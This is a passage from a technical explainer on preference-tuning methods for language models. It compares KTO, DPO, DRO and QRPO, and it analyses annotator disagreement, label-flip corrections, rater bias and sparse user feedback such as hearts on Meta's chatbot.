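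Training raises the log-ratios of desirable responses above the reference point $z_0$ and pushes those of undesirable responses below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default, and developers change them mainly when one label is much more common than the other.

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Subtracting it is meant to avoid rewarding crude changes. If the model raises the probability of a good email by making all similar text more probable, the divergence also rises and the difference $g_\theta(y)-z_0$ doesn't change.

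Measuring the divergence properly would mean generating new text throughout training, so KTO uses an estimate. It shifts the responses in a small batch by one place, so that the first prompt goes with the second response, the second prompt with the third, and the last prompt with the first response. A request for an email to Dana might end up with a recipe for soup. The average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative, is the reference point for every example in the batch:

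$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1.$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the matched responses would give a worse reference point, because people often picked them as clear examples of good or bad answers, and their log-ratios are unusually large. The estimate from mismatched responses is still biased. If the model has already had supervised training on the desirable responses, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $z_0$ to zero to save computation.

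KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and modeled on their prospect theory, which describes how people value uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, each further dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity, but replaces the original curve with the logistic function, which is more numerically stable. It omits the theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, since users never see the probabilities of a model's responses. Loss aversion is optional, and the default weights for gains and losses are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the curve for how people judge text almost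 certainly differs from one fitted to gambles.

The curve matters because it flattens at both ends. For a desirable response, the update is proportional to the slope of the curve. DPO's loss has a slope that flattens only once the model is right:

| $\beta$ × distance above the reference point | Slope in KTO | Slope of DPO's loss at the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
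| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

KTO nearly ignores the examples that the model gets most wrong, which helps if they are mislabelled and hurts if they are merely difficult.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, they split preference pairs into single answers, labelling the chosen ones desirable and the rejected ones undesirable. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those used for supervised training. After supervised training, KTO did about as well as DPO or better at every size. Without it, KTO did significantly better than DPO on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, partly because DPO's answers became long and rambling. On the Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly.

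The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI judge rated the answers. It then took out parts of KTO one at a time:

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
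| KTO with a curve shaped like DPO's | 42.5% | 43.2% |

Removing the reference point lowered KTO's scores by about four points on each test. Giving KTO a curve like DPO's lowered them by 11.0 and 9.4 points and erased most of its lead, so KTO's flattening curve seems to explain more of the gain than the reference point does.

For the row with one answer per prompt, the team randomly kept one answer from each pair, which halved the data, and KTO still beat DPO. A similar test on another dataset, OpenAssistant, cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate was 63.1%, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the difference could be chance.

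These tests resemble real thumbs-up data less than they appear to, because their labels come from comparing two answers to the same prompt. Even after the second answer is removed, the first answer's label still shows which of the two was preferred. A bad answer to a hard prompt is labelled desirable if the other answer was worse, and a good answer to an easy prompt is labelled undesirable if the other was better. Each label is therefore relative to a baseline for its own prompt, which a real thumbs-up lacks.

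These results are from 2024, and KTO's advantage has not held up consistently on newer models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code and data, changing only the method. KTO was slightly ahead of DPO at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and behind at 7 billion. Li separately tested 20 loss functions from the DPO family, including KTO, and none beat the original DPO by a statistically significant margin. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used both methods as baselines on seven mathematics benchmarks, and neither was consistently better.

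KTO did better than DPO in training agents that search the web. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) labelled whole searches as desirable if they ended in a well-supported answer and undesirable if they failed, for instance by timing out. For DPO, it paired desirable searches with undesirable ones from the same pool.

| Model | Test | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 49.1% | 51.2% |
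| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | average of seven mathematics tests | 47.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | average of seven mathematics tests | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | average of seven mathematics tests | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 200 BrowseComp questions | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 200 BrowseComp questions | 63.5% | 66.5% |

The search agents scored 53.5% and 65.0% before this stage, so DPO lowered both scores. The gap between the methods is 15 questions for the smaller agent and 6 for the larger. Chen and colleagues say these figures do not establish significance, and that the test compares two training recipes rather than the methods alone, because the methods received the data in different forms.

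None of the newer comparisons used ratings from users, but they suggest that the choice between KTO and DPO matters little when a developer has pairs. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five training objectives, including KTO and DPO, by training models on one kind of text, such as Reddit posts, and testing them on another, such as news articles. Consistent with the other comparisons, it found that how the model was adapted to the new kind of text often mattered more than the choice of objective. The better reason to choose KTO is that it can use records that DPO can't.

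### Is one reference point enough?

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO in effect assumes the same normalising term for every prompt in a batch, and that this biases it toward worse policies. The effect is easiest to see with thumbs. Suppose users like 90% of the logged emails and 30% of the logged tax answers. At the first update, with DRO's value set to the average score for each prompt, the pushes on a response's log-probability are as follows (the two methods use different scales, so only the signs and the averages are comparable):

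| Method and prompt | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO, email | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| DRO, tax question | +0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |
| KTO, email | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| KTO, tax question | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

DRO treats a rejected email as strong evidence and an approved one as weak evidence, because approval was expected. KTO gives every rating the same weight, so on average it trains the policy to imitate the logged emails and avoid the logged tax answers, including tax answers that were as good as anyone could expect. These average effects would cancel if the current policy had written the log, but they do not cancel when the log is old.

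In experiments by Richemond and colleagues, PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged DRO's answers better than KTO's 63.4% of the time on a T5 model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% of the time on one with 3 billion. The researchers tuned the KL coefficient for KTO but not for DRO, which makes the result more convincing. However, some of the gap may be due to how they converted the data. UltraFeedback provides numerical scores and KTO needs binary labels, so they labelled a response desirable if its score was above the average for its batch. DRO was therefore trained on the full scores, while KTO was given only one bit per response, based on the same kind of shared baseline that causes trouble in the example of the email and the tax question.

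A test within DRO gives cleaner evidence that knowing what to expect from each prompt helps when feedback comes as scores. When the researchers replaced the separate value for each prompt with a single value for the whole batch, the win rate over the starting model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%. Using the policy network to produce the values, instead of a separate network, had a larger effect, lowering the win rate to below 58%.

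KTO's defenders can answer that $z_0$ is meant only to control where the loss flattens, not to estimate the normalising term. Ethayarajh and colleagues and *Humanline* (2025) both describe its purpose this way, and Ethayarajh and colleagues do not let the gradient pass through it. It changes the size of an update but never its direction, which comes from the label. Matrenok and colleagues similarly say that KTO drops the normalising term and optimises a different objective, human utility, for which the term is irrelevant. This answers the charge that KTO estimates the term badly, but the imbalance between easy and hard prompts remains, and the defence gives up the guarantee of reaching the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty.

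Some evidence suggests that crude reference points also work. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) used KTO on a model that writes by refining a whole text in parallel, for which the usual reference point takes too much computation. They replaced it with the average log-ratio of the batch, and an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. They also proved that this average minimises the random error from their probability estimates, but only among baselines that are the same for the whole batch, so separate baselines could still do better. The mathematics experiments of Oh and colleagues are more relevant here, because their labels record whether an answer is correct, not whether it beat another. In those experiments, KTO scored within two points of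 DPO on all three models.

The objection is sound in theory, and the problem it describes probably lowers scores by a few points in practice, more when prompts differ widely in difficulty and when a different model wrote the logged answers. Nobody seems to have compared DRO and KTO on a current model with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments because it had no open implementation and is harder to train, as it optimises two networks at once. They left out KTO because earlier work had found it weaker than DPO on similar benchmarks.

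Their method, QRPO, changes the scores so that the bar no longer varies. For each prompt it samples answers from the reference policy, scores them, and replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of those answers that score no higher. The 0.6 answer might get a quantile of 0.05 on the email and 0.95 on the tax question. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the normalising term is always

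$$Z=\beta\left(e^{1/\beta}-1\right).$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.77, so training makes an answer more probable if it beats at least 77% of the answers the reference policy would write. The same threshold is correct for every prompt because the quantile already accounts for each prompt's difficulty.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, QRPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 50.6%, compared with 47.7% for DPO, with one dataset, and 49.8%, compared with 39.4%, with another. On Mistral 7B, QRPO led by 2.3 points with the first dataset and had no lead with the second. One to three extra answers per prompt were enough for these results, but each had to be scored, here by a reward model. Users who give one answer a thumbs up or down will not rate three more, so the method is better suited to feedback that has already been used to train a reward model than to the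 clicks themselves.

### What a rating scale assumes

Methods that use scores directly also assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Under the optimal policy, each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the reference policy, by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reward is a number of stars, moving from two stars to three therefore has the same effect as moving from four to five. Users may not treat these steps as equal. Where five stars is the usual rating for anything acceptable, four stars signals a complaint, while two and three stars both mean that the answer was bad. QRPO avoids the problem because a quantile depends only on the order of the scores.

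Turning the scores into labels also avoids working out what score to expect from each prompt, but it can mislabel answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest calling scores above some threshold desirable and those below it undesirable, with more weight on extreme scores. With a threshold of 0.5 for all prompts, the 0.6 answer is desirable both as an email and as a tax answer. Labelling the email undesirable requires a higher threshold for emails, and choosing that threshold requires working out what score to expect from each prompt.

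Rating one answer at a time also assumes that raters use the scale alike. Suppose a strict rater gives good drafts three stars and poor ones one, while a lenient rater gives five and three. Three stars then means a good draft from the strict rater and a poor one from the lenient rater. If the baseline is the overall average of three, the model learns nothing from the three-star ratings, only from the strict rater's low scores and the lenient rater's high ones. Subtracting each rater's own average, two for the strict rater and four for the lenient one, restores the difference between good and poor drafts for both. That requires knowing who gave each rating and having several ratings from each person, on prompts of similar difficulty. The value network in DRO takes only the prompt as input, so it can't make this correction, and neither can rescaling all the scores together, as Richemond and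 colleagues did. Comparisons avoid the problem because the same person judges both answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have it in a simpler form, since each user decides what counts as acceptable.

Scores also bunch together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models rate single answers from 5,000 preference pairs, ten times each. Even the most consistent models gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. On a ten-point scale, some strong models gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8, which left little room to rate the chosen ones higher. People may rate differently, although on one benchmark where people and GPT-4 both rated answers out of five, people gave a slightly higher average (3.81 against 3.62).

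A finer rating scale can reduce ties but increase ranking errors. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both answers in a pair the same rating 42% of the time and ranked them in the wrong order 7% of the time, taking GPT-4's preference as correct. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27%, but wrong rankings rose to 12%. Girrbach and colleagues got better results by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, which can separate two answers that would both have received an 8. Human ratings don't come with these probabilities, and the nearest substitute is to ask several people to rate the same answer.

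## Mistaken, biased and conflicting judgments

People often disagree about the same answer. Suppose most users choose the short draft of an email and one chooses the long draft. That user may have clicked the wrong button, which is a random error. The user may have mistaken length for care, as many people do, which is a systematic bias. Or the user may prefer long emails, which is not a mistake. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, and researchers often call all three noise.

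### How often people agree

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed most about law and regulation and least about the arts. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

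People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten participants who judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 58.6% of the 29 where they had first called one answer slightly better. A person who errs at random on one choice in five would be equally consistent overall, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds rather than erred.

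Two annotators therefore disagree more often than either one errs. By the same arithmetic, if slips were the only cause of disagreement, each expert would need to slip on only 17% of pairs to bring their agreement down to 71.4%. A model that always sided with the majority would match about 86% of the individual judgments, so *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is too pessimistic in treating 71.4% as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on those labels. In *TaP*, agreement between language models and human annotators reached 90.33%, higher than the agreement among the humans.

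Many disagreements are about whether there is any difference worth reporting. Five annotators in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared 120 pairs and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Without a tie option, many of these ties become arbitrary preferences.

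### What random flips do

The simplest model of slips assumes that each recorded choice has the same probability $e$ of being the reverse of the real one. If the short draft truly wins a share $p$ of comparisons, its recorded share is

$$(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e.$$

When $e$ is 0.2, a true share of 90% appears as 74%. The table also gives the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model would fit to each share.

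| True share | Recorded share | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better answer still wins as long as $e$ is below one half, but its margin shrinks, especially when the preference is clear. When $e = 0.2$, no answer can win more than 80% of the recorded comparisons, so the fitted gap never exceeds 1.39. Suppose the 99% preference concerns a wrong date and the 60% preference concerns tone. The flips reduce the date's weight from about eleven times that of tone to less than six times.

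The Bradley–Terry model already allows for some inconsistency, mostly on close pairs. The flip model adds errors that are equally likely on close and clear pairs. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two patterns, since the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent when their first preference was slight.

### Smoothing the labels or correcting the loss

Two changes to the DPO loss deal with flips by training on every pair in both directions. Write $\mathcal{L}(w\succ l)$ for the loss on the recorded order and $\mathcal{L}(l\succ w)$ for the loss on the reverse. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing, a general technique for making classifiers less confident:

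$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}=(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w\succ l)+e\,\mathcal{L}(l\succ w).$$

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(w\succ l)-e\,\mathcal{L}(l\succ w)}{1-2e}.$$

When $e$ is 0.2, the conservative weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the robust weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The negative weight cancels the effect of the flipped labels on average. Of every ten pairs, the eight with the right label each contribute 1.33 times the correct loss, and the two with the wrong label each contribute −0.33 times the correct loss. The correct loss therefore has an average weight of (8 × 1.33 − 2 × 0.33) / 10 = 1, and the reversed loss has an average weight of (2 × 1.33 − 8 × 0.33) / 10 = 0.

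Given the recorded share of 74%, robust DPO recovers the true 90%. Conservative DPO fits 64%, because it shrinks a margin that the flips have already shrunk. Smoothing limits confidence instead of undoing the errors, as the strength of each method's correction shows:

| Model's predicted chance of the recorded choice | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.13 |
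| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO widens the gap between the two answers until the model gives the recorded choice an 80% chance, and narrows it beyond that point. This helps with pairs that have only one judgment, for which plain DPO keeps widening the gap. Robust DPO widens the gap more strongly than plain DPO on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones.

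Both methods need a value for $e$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the developer knows it, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on data held out from training. A wrong value matters more for robust DPO, and guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. If $e$ is really 0.2 and the developer sets it to 0.1, robust DPO estimates a true share of 80% instead of 90%. If the developer sets it to 0.3, the estimate is 110%, which no reward gap can fit, so training keeps widening the gap.

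Developers cannot determine $e$ from the comparisons alone, because a recorded share of 74% could come from a 90% preference with some labels flipped or a 74% preference with none flipped. They need other evidence, such as repeated questions or planted pairs with an obvious right answer.

### How much flips hurt in practice

Chowdhury and colleagues show that when a fraction $e$ of the preference labels are flipped, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

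A controlled experiment found a similar pattern, with mild damage at low noise and severe damage at high noise. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define the correct labels, so they could set the share of wrong labels exactly. Below 30% noise, each further 10 points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate over the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

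The result was about the same whether the wrong labels were purely random, concentrated on close calls, or due to an inaccurate reward model. Discarding pairs with similar scores improved training for the last two kinds of noise, even though it removed more than half of the data. It made no difference for purely random errors, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter also used the scores that defined the right answers, which no developer has when working with human judgments. A stronger KL penalty did not reliably help and sometimes hurt.

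Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction, robust DPO, by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped. A classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The test conditions suit the method, since the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference and then flipped the labels uniformly.

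A newer test was less favourable. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. The table shows win rates, judged by a reward model, against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
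|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing made the results worse, as expected if it shrinks the margins a second time. The unbiased correction recovered only part of the loss, which also fits the theory, because it removes the average error but still needs more data. The two methods at the bottom treat each pair separately.

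### Trusting the model over the label

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts pairs by the model's margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. A margin well above the recent average suggests a correct label, one well below it suggests a flipped label, and one near it suggests a tie. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the order reversed, and a term that discourages any gap between the two answers. RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) gives each pair a weight between 1, which keeps the label, and 0, which reverses it. It lowers the weight only when the model clearly contradicts the label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, and it ignores the pair at 50% and reverses it above that.

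Having only one judgment per pair limits all such methods. When the true reward gap is 2, 12% of honest choices favour the worse answer, and these look the same as flipped labels. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels were equally common, even a detector given the true rewards would misclassify 12% of such pairs. In their language-model experiment, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels but also 11–13% of the others, and at most half of the labels it flagged were actually flipped.

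PLC-DPO corrected flipped and unflipped pairs at the same rate in that experiment, so detecting flips can't explain its success there. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, by 53.8% to 46.2% for PLC-DPO and 52.8% to 47.2% for RW-DPO. The public dataset may already contain mistakes, or reducing the influence of pairs that the model contradicts may help for some other reason. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own tests. With 20% of the labels corrupted, a corrupted pair received a higher flip weight than an uncorrupted one about 73% of the time.

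A method that overrides human labels can also entrench the model's early errors. Cho and colleagues therefore train with ordinary DPO at first and correct only the labels the model is confident about. Without these safeguards, the average win rate over DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%.

KTO offers a milder form of the same protection, because its curve flattens at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's effect on the weights approaches zero as its log-ratio moves far above or below the reference point, provided that the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. However, KTO can also underfit difficult examples whose labels are correct. To reduce this, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data. KTO also lacks this protection at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero.

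### Errors that lean the same way

Suppose a short draft is better than a long one by 0.5 reward points, but the long one gains a full point just for looking thorough. The short draft then wins 38% of comparisons instead of the 62% it should win. Randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels can only shrink the margin, but a bias like this can reverse the preference, and every rater can share it.

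Cho and colleagues list length and confident wording among the superficial cues that distort preference labels. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, adds formatting, a tendency to judge an answer by its opening, and a bias toward answers that agree with the user. Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than the bias toward agreement, which few labelling instructions would mention.

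Corrections based on a single flip rate do not address bias. In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the total error in the learned preferences and, separately, the error in their direction. The error in direction is the relevant one for bias, because a preference for accuracy that has partly become a preference for length points in the wrong direction.

| Type of flip | Method | Total error | Error in direction |
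|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DPO | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Random | Robust DPO | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Tied to an irrelevant feature | DPO | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Tied to an irrelevant feature | Robust DPO | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Robust DPO restored some of the preferences' lost strength but did not change their direction. RW-DPO did only slightly better on the second kind of flip, with an error in direction of 0.57. If the model has learned to prefer long answers, a detector that relies on the model's own preferences treats the biased labels as correct and the labels of people who judged the content as flips.

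### When people want different things

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 cases of disagreement from each of two datasets. The causes included length, format, personal taste and whether the model should have refused the request. Annotators as a group tend to favour long answers, but individuals often differed over how long an answer should be. Correcting for the average length bias would therefore leave some of them with answers they find too long or too short.

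Ethayarajh and colleagues analyse what DPO does with such contradictions. If a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B, DPO's best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}.$$

With $p$ at 60% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the first factor is 58, so the policy still favours B, the minority's choice, if the reference policy was more than 58 times as likely to write B as A. If both answers have 100 tokens, an average difference of about 4% in the probability of each token is enough to produce that ratio. With $\beta$ at 1, the reference policy only needs to be more than 1.5 times as likely to write B as A.

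When its two weights are equal, each KTO update instead makes A more likely relative to B. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this better worst-case behavior, and recommend KTO for data with many errors and contradictions and DPO for cleaner data. However, they are comparing DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. DPO also moves toward A, but stops where the KL penalty balances the preference. KTO keeps moving toward A whether the majority is 51% or 99%, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge conflicts with many theories of fairness.

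Following the majority may itself be the wrong goal. Suppose draft A leaves out the time zone of the meeting and draft B includes it. For 60% of users, whose colleagues all work nearby, the time zone is clutter, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The other 40% write to people abroad, who could miss the meeting without it, so A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. If each user picks the draft they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, even though its average value is 0.6 and B's is 4.

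The majority here made no mistake, so a flip correction has no error to fix. With $e$ set to 0.2, robust DPO would estimate that 67% of users prefer A.

The outcome depends on how people choose. If they followed the Bradley–Terry model, the 60% would often pick B because they hardly care, and A would win only 44% of comparisons. Inconsistent choices are therefore some evidence of how much people care, but they help little in measuring strong preferences, because a person who values B at 10 and one who values it at 1,000 both choose it almost every time.

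### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a passing mood. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often, ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. This corresponds to the voting rule of the same name.

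Under this rule, adding a third draft can change the order of the first two. Draft C includes the time zone but rambles. When it is added, the 60% rank the drafts A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Draft | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model now ranks B first, although 60% of users still prefer A to B and nobody's opinion has changed. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer includes. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first again.

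In this example the Borda count happens to favour the draft with the higher average value, but it is not guaranteed to. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, as a passing mood might. They also prove that, in general, comparisons alone cannot reveal the ranking by average value, however many there are. For instance, if B were worth only 0.1 to the 40% in the time-zone example, they would make the same choices, but A would have the higher average value.

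Numerical ratings could show how strongly people feel, but only if one person's 10 means the same as another's. Even then, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their own method at least shows where judgments conflict. It gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, and answers that people judge inconsistently get a wide range. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they trained the reward models without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

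| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of rewards, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of rewards, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range helped only once the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that one group of judgments favours and the other condemns. This cautious scoring suits safety better than matters of taste, where it would penalise any answer that divides people. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

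### What more judgments can fix

Random slips in human judgments average out when a developer collects more pairs or asks more people about each one. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is therefore too pessimistic about them when it argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. If each person slips 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time and a majority of five 6%. However, a model learns less from three judgments of one pair than from one judgment of each of three pairs. By the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues, a developer facing that slip rate needs 2.8 times as many judgments as without slips if each pair is judged once, and 4.8 times as many if each pair is decided by a majority of three. Repeated judgments are worthwhile when pairs are scarce, or when the developer needs to estimate the flip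 rate or find out where people disagree.

More judgments from people with the same bias only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the short draft wins 38% of comparisons because the long one looks thorough, it will still win about 38% after a million more. Correcting the bias requires different data, such as comparisons between drafts of equal length or judgments from people who check the content against a source.

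When users really disagree, having more people judge each pair would show that they split 60 to 40 over including the time zone, but not that one side cares ten times as much. Recording who gave each judgment would let the assistant include the time zone only for users who write to people abroad. If everyone must receive the same draft, someone has to decide how much weight to give each group's preference.

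## Feedback that is rarely given and rarely positive

Collecting more judgments averages out random errors, but a developer who relies on users gets only the judgments they choose to give. Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about one message in a thousand and gave no judgment on the rest. A product that also invites complaints may collect more judgments, nearly all of them unfavourable.

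### One heart in a thousand messages

Users send a heart by pressing and holding a message and picking the emoji. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as approval, and linked to lasting satisfaction. They tested that link on new users, counting a user as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When a user's share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up messages went with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down messages it went with 7% lower odds.

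The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that more lovable messages bring people back, because people who already enjoy chatbots may be more likely both to send hearts and to return. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts.

The researchers then trained a reward model, built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a message would receive a heart. The model took up to ten turns of conversation as input. The training set held a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, compared with about 1,000 at the natural rate.

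On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a hearted message above an unhearted one 85% of the time. This is weak evidence that it can choose between two answers to the same prompt, because hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the model could do well largely by detecting the kind of conversation. The 0.95 correlation with the rate of hearts in live use is better evidence, because every version of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts. But the correlation is based on ten versions, and a general shift in tone from one version to the next could produce it.

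Han and colleagues reported that the model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely respond positively to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they left the problem to a separate safety reward.

### Reading the predictions after upsampling

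Raising hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the training data changes what the predictions mean. The odds of a heart, which are the chance of one divided by the chance of none, go from 1 in 999 to 1 in 9, an increase of 111 times. A model trained on the enriched data learns the inflated odds. If $p'$ is its prediction and $p$ the real chance, then

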